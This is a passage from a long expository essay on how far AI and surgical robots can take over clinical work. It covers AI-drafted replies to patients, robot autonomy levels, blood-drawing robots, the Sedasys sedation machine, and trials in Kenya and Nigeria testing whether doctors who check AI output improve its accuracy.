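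*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also finds that raters often judged the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' replies. Length may explain part of the advantage. In the comparison with members of the public, people were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, while the length of AI replies made no difference, so doctors might sound kinder if they had more time to write.

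In all of these studies, raters judged a single piece of text, and they were usually not the patients who had asked. Explaining something in person also involves noticing when the patient stops following. A text-only program can check by asking questions, but it can't see how the patient reacts, such as by going pale at the word "biopsy".

Routine counselling is probably the first part of this work that AI can take over from doctors. Adam Rodman, an internist who has worked with Google as a visiting researcher, expects AI to be better than doctors at advising patients about sleep and eating habits (Kolata, 2026, *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*). The patient can supply most of the information, advice to eat more vegetables rarely does sudden harm, and a program can pass unusual questions to a nurse. Doctors often skip such advice for lack of time, so the program may provide counselling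 that many patients never received.

### The same words under a different name

Patients' opinion of an answer also depends on who they think wrote it. Reis and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,300 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told it came from an AI, even if they were told a physician had worked with the AI.

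Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar penalty in nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people described emotional situations and received supportive replies. An AI wrote the replies, but people felt better supported when they believed a person had written them. The penalty came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Given a choice, people who wanted emotional engagement preferred a human.

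Telling patients that AI was involved matters less for ordinary medical questions if the answer is good. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee read replies to invented messages, some written by physicians and others by GPT-3.5 with light editing by physicians. Participants preferred the AI replies regardless of how serious the question was or whether they knew AI was involved. Disclosure lowered their satisfaction only slightly.

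These results seem compatible. An explanation of a cholesterol result is useful if it is clear and correct, wherever it came from. A sentence such as "I'm so sorry you are going through this" is partly about the person who wrote it, so it loses much of its meaning if no person did. A clinic can avoid the penalty by sending AI drafts under a doctor's name, but in Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people who only suspected that AI had helped also felt less supported. If patients come to expect AI in every message, even a doctor's own kind words may mean less to them.

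### Bad news, consent and reluctant patients

Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, rehearses with a chatbot before talking to a dying patient about whether to insert a feeding tube. Kolata reports that Chen has the chatbot play the doctor while he plays the patient, and then they swap. He finds the exercise uncomfortable because the chatbot is so good at it, but he still has the real conversation himself.

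Lee Schwamm, a neurologist at Yale, told Kolata that "you want to look someone in the eye" when explaining how long they have to live. Other doctors she interviewed stressed that they know their patients' values and families. A doctor's promise, such as "I'll come back tomorrow, and we will control the pain," is comforting because the doctor can keep it. A busy person's attention also shows the patient that someone thinks they matter, which a program can't show by always being available.

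In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the bioethicist John Lantos writes that he now expects AI to counsel patients and discuss their prognosis, while "Doctors will insert the stents." This is nearly the reverse of the older belief that machines would do medicine's paperwork and leave the humane part to doctors, and Lantos thinks doctors have been too confident in that belief. He generalises from his own experience. But many patients now get bad news from a tired stranger with five minutes to spare, and his argument has some force if that is the alternative to a chatbot.

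In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yet OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Some opinions have presumably changed since 2023, but the two figures also measure different things, because people can ask a chatbot about a rash without giving up their doctor. Heavy use shows that people accept a machine as an extra source of advice, and perhaps as the only one when no doctor is available, but not that they would choose it for a conversation about dying.

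Before a patient consents to an operation, someone has to explain the risks and alternatives, check that the patient understands them, and make sure the decision is voluntary. A program can explain the risks, repeat the explanation as often as necessary, and ask the patient to put them in their own words. It may also give the patient more time to talk than a surgeon who is due in the operating theatre. But a patient may agree only because her son is in the room, and a program on a tablet is unlikely to detect that. The surgeon could leave the explanation to the program and then talk briefly with the patient about any questions and doubts.

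Persuading a reluctant patient may depend less on a human speaker than doctors assume. Hou and colleagues (2025) gave parents in China a chatbot that answered questions about the human papillomavirus vaccine. Within two weeks, 7.1% of them had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents without the chatbot. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a conversation with a doctor.

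Patients who have consulted a chatbot can also be harder for a doctor to persuade. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot, physicians were less likely to call their patients "very compliant" if more of them had used it. The estimated difference between a physician whose patients all used the chatbot and one whose patients didn't is about 22 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise. Patients who question a prescription may be better informed or may have been misled, and it's impossible to tell which from a physician's rating of compliance.

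**End-of-life decisions.** Deciding whether to insert a feeding tube fails most of the hand-over conditions. A program can easily be given facts about survival, but the clinician may learn what the patient would have wanted only when two daughters start to disagree. The decision may be irreversible, and nobody can check it afterwards against the patient's wishes. Almost every family is an exception in some way, and a doctor who took over halfway would have to rebuild trust as well as read the transcript. A clinician also has to be accountable for the treatment that follows. Later questions are easier to hand over. A family that heard the prognosis from a doctor in the afternoon may want to know at midnight what a feeding tube feels like, and a chatbot could tell them.

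## Surgery and other work done by hand

A chatbot can explain a feeding tube to a family, but inserting one requires the ability to see, grip and cut. Robots with those abilities have advanced much more slowly than language models. Machines already perform a few procedures with little manual help from a surgeon, mostly those in which the surgeon can plan every movement in advance.

### What the hands have to do

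Suppose a surgeon removes a gallbladder through small holes in the abdomen, using a camera and long, thin instruments. She has to find the duct and artery she will clip, which may lie under fat or blood (perceiving). She chooses which tissue to free first (planning) and pulls hard enough to stretch it without tearing it (controlling force). If the artery bleeds, she may have only seconds to find the source and stop it (recovering). Soft tissue changes shape whenever an instrument touches it, so a plan based on an earlier scan soon goes out of date.

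*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes a surgeon removing gallbladders from two live pigs by controlling humanoid robots from a console. The instruments had to pivot around the entry holes, which was difficult because these points kept shifting as the animals breathed and the robots' bases drifted slightly.

Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models, which could draw on an enormous amount of existing text. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out that surgeons using hand-held instruments leave only a video, with no record of how the instruments moved. In a US sample from 2012 to 2019, surgeons used hand-held instruments for three-quarters of keyhole operations on the abdomen.

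Recordings from one setting may also be of little use in another. When Yee and colleagues trained a robot to operate on live rabbits, adding recordings from dead rabbits made almost no difference once they had enough from live ones.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers rate surgical robots by how much they can do without the surgeon's hands. This version of the scale combines the definitions in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* and gives an example for each level.

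| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The surgeon, without a robot | Ordinary surgery |
| 1 | The surgeon controls every movement of the robot | The da Vinci robot |
| 2 | The robot does specific subtasks under supervision | Keeping the camera on the surgeon's instruments |
| 3 | The robot does whole tasks, and the surgeon watches and can step in | Sewing two ends of bowel together |
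| 4 | The robot does a complete procedure with minimal intervention | Reshaping a cornea with a laser |
| 5 | The robot operates without any human involvement | None yet |

About 86% of the surgical robots the FDA has cleared are at level 1, and 6% are at level 3. Some researchers use a different scale that puts robots like the da Vinci at level 0, so a level means little without the name of the scale.

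The levels also don't measure how hard the work is. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery at level 4, along with robots that mill bone for an implant and machines that aim radiation at a target in the brain. A robot that sews bowel has a lower rating but a much harder task, because bowel is soft and slippery and doesn't stay where the surgeon puts it.

### Clipping and cutting on pig organs

The best-known experiment with a robot that learned to operate comes largely from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. It had to clip the duct and the artery and then cut between the clips, which took 17 steps. The robot succeeded on all eight organs, none of which it had trained on, without anyone correcting it.

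*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people operated the robot on 34 other organs for about 17 hours to produce the training data. Annotators then divided the recordings into about 16,000 short demonstrations with labels such as "grab gallbladder". The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), says the team also deliberately caused problems, such as a missed grasp, and then recorded how to recover from them.

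The system consists of two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first processes recent camera images and issues an instruction in English, either the next step or a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The second turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement. The first network identified the next step correctly 97% of the time. At that rate it would make about one error every 100 seconds, so the robot had to be able to recover. The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science.

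The risk of failure adds up over a long operation. If each of the 17 steps had a 1% chance of going irreparably wrong, about 16% of operations would fail (1 − 0.99¹⁷). Eight successes in eight attempts can't rule out that failure rate, because they are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so a 1% failure rate would affect about 7,000 patients a year.

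In a preliminary comparison, the robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon but moved its instruments less, and more smoothly. Both used tools modified so they didn't actually clip or cut, which allowed them to work on the same organs.

ZME Science puts the system at level 4, which seems generous. A surgeon also has to expose the duct and the artery beforehand and detach the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. A person reloaded the clips and changed the instruments, and the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through keyhole incisions. Dead organs don't bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment tested planning and recovery from the robot's own mistakes much better than recovery from surprises.

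### Learning robots in live animals

An older Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, had already operated on live animals. In 2022 it sewed bowel together in four pigs, and its stitches were more even than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, as Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* explains.

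Yee and colleagues have since tested a two-armed robot that learned its movements. To train it, they attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 attempts at removing the appendix in four live rabbits, most of them rehearsals without a real cut. They then tried the robot on four other rabbits. In three of them, it gripped and lifted the appendix, closed a second instrument on it and cut it with an electric current, taking 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, the control software stopped an arm before the operation began, and a surgeon operated by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

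The robot could make the right movements, but the surgeon still placed the instruments and pressed a key to move it to the next phase. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise the phase from the camera image, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

The study also found that a robot's score on recorded operations can be misleading. Yee and colleagues compared several versions of their program in a simulator. As the versions got better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements, the share of attempts in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry hole rose from 6% to 69%. Old recordings are a much weaker test of a surgical robot than old scans are of image-reading software, from which a hospital can learn a lot, because the robot's movements change what it sees next.

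Other projects automate the work of the surgeon's assistant. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, trained a robot to move the camera on request. On a model of the body, it always focused on a target, gave an overview and stopped when asked, but it levelled the picture in only half of the attempts. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated robots that follow the thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that such help is feasible. Mistakes in these tasks are easy to see and usually harmless, so robots that assist may well reach hospitals before robots that cut. They would replace some of the work of assistants and junior doctors, who learn by watching the surgeon while they assist.

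### Automatic steps in patients

A robot in Shanghai has already inserted stents, a task Lantos predicted doctors would keep while AI talked to the patients. *Unleashing the Potential* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people treated for a dangerously widened aorta, the body's main artery. Doctors usually repair it by pushing a fabric-covered tube up from the groin and opening it inside the weak section.

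Surgeons measured the route on a CT scan and programmed the distance, speed and rotation for each step. The robot advanced the tube at 10 millimetres a second, slowed to 1 millimetre a second near the target, and released it. The surgeon confirmed every step before the next began, and the robot was set to stop if it met more than 2 newtons of resistance, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. Surgeons still did one difficult step by hand, guiding a wire into the tube's second branch.

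All four procedures succeeded without major complications, in an average of 110 minutes. Liang and colleagues also report that automation saved time, but they compared procedures on plastic models of arteries with those on earlier patients, so this is weak evidence about real operations. None of the four patients had difficult anatomy. The robot did not learn or interpret visual input, and it could work from a list of numbers only because an artery guides the instrument along a fairly predictable path.

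The level 4 machines already in routine use also depend on a predictable target. An eye surgeon sets the parameters and attaches the eye to the laser, which then cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. Bone keeps its shape while a robot mills it. A patient's jaw can move, but *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that tracks small head movements with an infrared camera while it drills the bone and places the implants.

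These machines probably make the cut more precise, but they save surgeons little time. Someone still has to decide whether the patient should have the operation, approve the plan, position the patient and stay nearby. Laser eye surgery, for example, is highly autonomous, but a surgeon is still present.

### Drawing blood and scanning with ultrasound

Drawing blood is a simpler manual task, and on 19 August the FDA (2026) authorised Aletta, the first standalone robot to do it on its own. Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *FDA Clears First Robot That Draws Blood On Its Own* that the device finds a vein in the arm with near-infrared light and ultrasound and is for adults at outpatient clinics. According to Shroff (2026), in *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, one phlebotomist, a worker trained to draw blood, can supervise three of the machines.

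Results from other robots suggest how often that person would have to step in. *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports that a robot at a Shanghai hospital punctured the vein successfully in 94.3% of cases, based on data from 6,255 patients, or about one failure in 18. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* describes another device that succeeded with 97% of ordinary veins and 87% of difficult ones. A failed attempt is obvious at once and usually leaves the patient with a bruise. But most doctors handed this task to other staff long ago, so the robots will save physicians little time.

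Ultrasound matters more to doctors, because in many countries they do the scans themselves. The operator has to press the probe against the skin at the right angle and adjust it while watching the picture. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots can steady the probe's movement and regulate its contact with the skin while a clinician stays in charge. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, would be an easy place to start with scans that a robot does alone, since it lies just under the skin and isn't obscured by ribs or gas as abdominal organs are. A robot that scans and a program that reads the result could together take over the complete examination.

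### Sedasys

Anaesthesia looks well suited to automation because the task is to keep a few measurements within limits. In closed-loop anaesthesia, sensors track the drug's effect and a program adjusts the dose, much as an automated insulin pump does. Mistakes are more urgent than with insulin, though, because a patient who receives too much anaesthetic may stop breathing within minutes.

Johnson & Johnson built a more limited machine called Sedasys. It gave the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations and monitored the patient's vital signs, so the team didn't need an anaesthesiologist. Sedasys cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016).

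The FDA agreed to an expedited review of the Sedasys sedation machine in April 2008, but approval took five years. Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* reports that the agency's outside advisers supported the machine in 2009, provided that a three-person team was present. But the agency rejected it in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the rejection. It had argued that safety data were lacking and that the machine couldn't manage a patient who lost consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

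After an appeal, the FDA (2013) approved the Sedasys machine for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential market at 15 million American procedures. Sales began in October 2014. By mid-2015 four hospitals were using the machine, according to Gizmodo Australia, and in March 2016 its maker withdrew it.

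The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* attributes Sedasys's failure to a lack of demand, and mentions anaesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of permitted procedures. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business, according to Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, so a product with weak sales was easy to drop.

Opposition can't be the whole explanation, since hospitals were free to buy the machine once the FDA had approved it. The savings may have been less attractive than they looked. The $2,000 was the price of sedation, and if an insurer had been paying the anaesthesiologist, a hospital that bought Sedasys would not necessarily have kept the difference. Hospitals also still needed anaesthesiologists for every major operation and for patients who were too ill for the machine or needed deeper sedation, so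 they would have gone on employing the same specialists while taking away some of their easiest work.

American clinics similarly made little use of retinal programs after the FDA authorised them. In both cases the machine could do the task and was allowed to, but the buyer had too little to gain from separating it from the rest of the work.

### Who has to stay in the room

| | Input arrives without a doctor | Errors detectable and limited | Exceptions cheap to pass on | Someone can lawfully answer |
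|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing blood | Yes | Yes: a missed vein is obvious | Yes: a phlebotomist takes over | Yes, in the US since 2026 |
| Scanning with ultrasound | Yes, if the robot can find the organ | Partly: a blurred picture is obvious, but a missed area isn't | Yes: a person repeats the scan | Usually only a clinician |
| Sedation for colonoscopy | Yes, for fairly healthy adults | Partly: monitors notice trouble, but it can become serious fast | Only if someone present can help the patient breathe | Yes, in the US from 2013, under a doctor-led team |
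| Laser eye surgery and bone milling | No: a surgeon approves the plan and the set-up | Partly: the machine can stop but can't undo a cut | Mostly: the surgeon is nearby | Yes, the surgeon |
| Gallbladder removal | No: a surgeon has to gain access first | Often not: an injury may stay hidden or bleed at once | No: the surgeon may have only seconds | Only a surgeon |

An operating robot would save much of a surgeon's time only if one surgeon could supervise several operations at once. Suppose a surgeon watches three robots, and each operation needs human hands for 10% of its length, at unpredictable moments. When one patient needs help, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other two needs it too (1 − 0.9²). A patient with a bleeding artery can't wait five minutes for the surgeon, the way a patient can wait for a phlebotomist to draw blood. Surgeons who mostly watched would also get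 less practice for such emergencies and could lose skill, an effect researchers have already looked for in colonoscopy.

Planned sequences are easier to supervise this way because the surgeon knows when each confirmation will come. A hospital could stagger three operations so that their difficult steps didn't coincide, though it would still need someone in each room who could handle an emergency.

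### Examining the patient

A physical examination is also manual work, but it produces information. Most diagnostic programs that did well on written cases relied on findings a clinician had already collected by hand.

A physical finding can change what a test result means. In the earlier example of breathless patients, a negative blood test lowered the risk of a clot in the lung from 20% to 2.4%. Suppose nobody had looked at their legs, and half of the patients with a clot have a swollen calf, compared with a tenth of the others. If the test works equally well with or without the swelling, the risk after a negative test is about 11% for patients with a swollen calf and 1.4% for the rest. A program that wasn't told about the swelling might send both groups home.

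Sensors can already replace parts of the physical examination. Patients can measure their own blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, cameras can record a rash, and an electronic stethoscope can send heart sounds to a program. Touch is harder to replace. A doctor who presses on an abdomen feels whether the muscles tense, watches the patient's face and uses both to decide where to press next.

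A nurse can also examine the patient, perhaps with a program suggesting what to look for. The suggestions would have to change as the patient talked, because a fixed checklist for breathlessness might cover the chest and leave out the legs. If the program added a leg examination as soon as the patient mentioned a long flight, the nurse could supply the findings and the doctor might not need to be there.

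Some examinations may become unnecessary, as slide-reading did when laboratories began testing for the virus. An ultrasound scan can show a clot in the leg directly, so cheaper scanning would make feeling the calf less important. But scanning everyone would also find harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests, so someone would still have to choose whom to scan.

The second hand-over condition, that errors are detectable, is the hardest for an examination to meet. Another clinician can check a recorded heart sound by listening to it, but can check a nurse's note of "abdomen soft" only by examining the patient again.

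## Whether a doctor who checks the AI improves its care

Doctors still check the output of most clinical AI. Radiologists correct drafted reports, clinicians sign the notes that AI scribes write, and in the first stage of Utah's pilot a doctor approves every renewal. The doctor is there to catch the program's mistakes, but can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A more accurate program leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers that the doctor could wrongly change.

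### The case against checking

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that language models already outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing certain chronic diseases. Their evidence includes the small insulin trial and studies of AMIE and Microsoft's orchestrator. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who reviews its work will usually make the result worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

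Two of the four have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Vinod disclosed his stake in Curai in a separate Khosla Ventures article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*. He wrote there that Curai's doctors supervise AI assistants, so the business doesn't yet work the way the essay recommends. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied to critics of these interests that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they promote. That is a weak defence, but the studies behind the essay are public and other people ran most of them.

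Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated patients, and a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example on cases with unusual features. The essay exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). It also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the essay's own evidence, which comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. Current models are probably more accurate than any of these, which strengthens the essay's argument but doesn't show how well doctors check them.

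The American Medical Association rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether someone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. Two physicians quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) argue that a human must be accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. That may be right, but it doesn't show that a doctor's checking improves those decisions.

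### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The doctor corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct answers. The accuracy after checking is

a + (1 − a)c − af

so checking helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af.

If an AI sees 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them, a doctor who corrects 40% of the 100 errors gains 40 right answers. If the doctor also overturns 5% of the 900 correct answers, that loses 45 right answers, and accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If the doctor overturns only 3% of them, that loses 27, and accuracy rises to 91.3%. A small difference in how often the doctor overturns correct answers therefore determines whether the check improves accuracy.

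The doctor's margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves. This table assumes that the doctor still corrects 40% of the errors.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Checking lowers accuracy if the doctor overturns more than |
|---|---|
| 70% | 17% of correct answers (about 1 in 6) |
| 90% | 4.4% (about 1 in 22) |
| 99% | 0.4% (about 1 in 250) |
| 99.9% | 0.04% (about 1 in 2,500) |

Emanuel used the last of these accuracies as an example in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. Few doctors could keep paying attention to a colleague's work if they disagreed with it so rarely.

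But the formula counts all mistakes equally. In the 5% example, the doctor prevents 40 errors and causes 45. If the 40 include missed heart attacks and the 45 are mostly unnecessary blood tests, patients are better off even though accuracy has fallen. The formula also keeps c and f fixed while a changes. A doctor who learns that a program is nearly always right will probably overrule it less, but may also stop looking for errors.

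A doctor does not have to check every answer. Suppose the program can flag the 100 patients for whom its confidence is lowest, and half of its 100 errors are among them. A doctor who reviews only those patients, again correcting 40% of the errors and spoiling 5% of the correct answers, corrects 20 errors and spoils two or three correct answers. Accuracy rises to about 91.8%, though the doctor reviews only a tenth of the patients. This is the purpose of escalation, and it depends on the program's confidence being lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

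### What the meta-analyses found

The essay's claim about checking rests largely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table compares the combination with whichever did better alone, using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in standard deviations.

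| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content such as text | +0.19 (not significant) |

On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two. A hospital that gives its doctors a good program should therefore expect an improvement, but may never notice that the program would have done better without them.

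Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred, or 63%.

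These experiments apply only roughly to medicine. At least 20 of them were medical, but others tested students or people doing small paid tasks online, and the experiments ended before most doctors had used a chatbot. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a small gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone (0.22), which could easily be chance. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against having a person redo the AI's decision, but it provides little evidence about dividing the work between them.

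People may also get better at working with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and argues that their result was pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. A radiologist who has used one program for two years may know which mistakes to expect from it, unlike someone who has used it for only an hour in a laboratory.

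Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, so averages across such studies need some caution.

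### Doctors who consult a language model

In one trial that the *JAMA* essay cites, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it. Those physicians used the chatbot as an aid rather than reviewing its finished answer, so the trial didn't directly test whether a doctor's review helps. Some of the gap may have come from what they asked it, or from not consulting it.

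The essay's best evidence from real patients is a study of 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system. The AI interviewed each patient by chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. Reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians', according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the visits were for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI also gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The result is therefore better evidence for a program that handles the easy patients and escalates the rest than for one that replaces the doctor.

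Other trials are less favourable to AI acting alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference either way. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. They gave high marks for medical validity to about 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised, 65% of the physicians' own texts and 53% of the unrevised drafts. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people added more when the task was writing something than when it was choosing an answer.

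Doctors can trust a program too little or too much. The *JAMA* essay emphasises *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate, which raises f in the formula. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among experts. Too much trust lowers c. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. One flawed suggestion proposed the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never been given. Physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. All of them had taken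 a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers.

An American study from 2023 had a clearer baseline, the diagnostic accuracy of its 457 clinicians without AI. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below that level when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the program had used barely helped. To do worse than they did unaided, the clinicians must have given up correct judgments of their own as well as missed the program's errors.

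The evidence is weak for one natural remedy, which is to have the doctor write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In a trial with 70 physicians, reasoning scores averaged 82% when the doctor went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The AI repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges examined when it had seen the doctor's list, but the two lists overlapped that completely in only 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has seen the doctor's diagnoses therefore gives a less independent second opinion than it appears to. Liu and colleagues also found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first.

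### A trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya

Very few trials have measured what happens to patients when clinicians use a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one covered here, which ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a program based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The program read what the officer typed into the record and offered advice without being asked, which the officer could accept or ignore.

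The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the program (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failure was slightly more common with the program in the raw figures and less likely with it after adjustment, but neither result shows a clear difference. The reversal is probably due to the uneven spread of patients across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

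The paperwork improved much more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate, the notes thorough and the treatment plan suitable when the officer had the program. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the program.

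The trial also recorded how officers responded to red alerts, the program's most serious warnings. The program issued one when it classified something the officer had entered as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

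If the panel was right, the officers failed to use much of the program's good advice, as Emanuel and his co-authors would predict. But the trial had no group in which the AI acted alone, so it can't show that patients would have done better without the officers. The panel also didn't see the patients in person, and an officer may have ignored a warning because of something about the patient that wasn't in the record.

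### Two verdicts on the same plans in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the patient in person matters. They followed 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from 30 January to 26 May 2025, so their language model was of about the same generation as the one in Kenya. A community health worker with three years' training saw each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after receiving the model's comments. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

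Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%. They said the model had improved their care in 95% of visits. The physicians who had seen the patients judged that 64% of the original plans contained an error. The revisions lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests.

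Academic physicians then reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients without having met them. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the model's help reduced that share by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients showed a reduction of only about 4 points, which was not significant.

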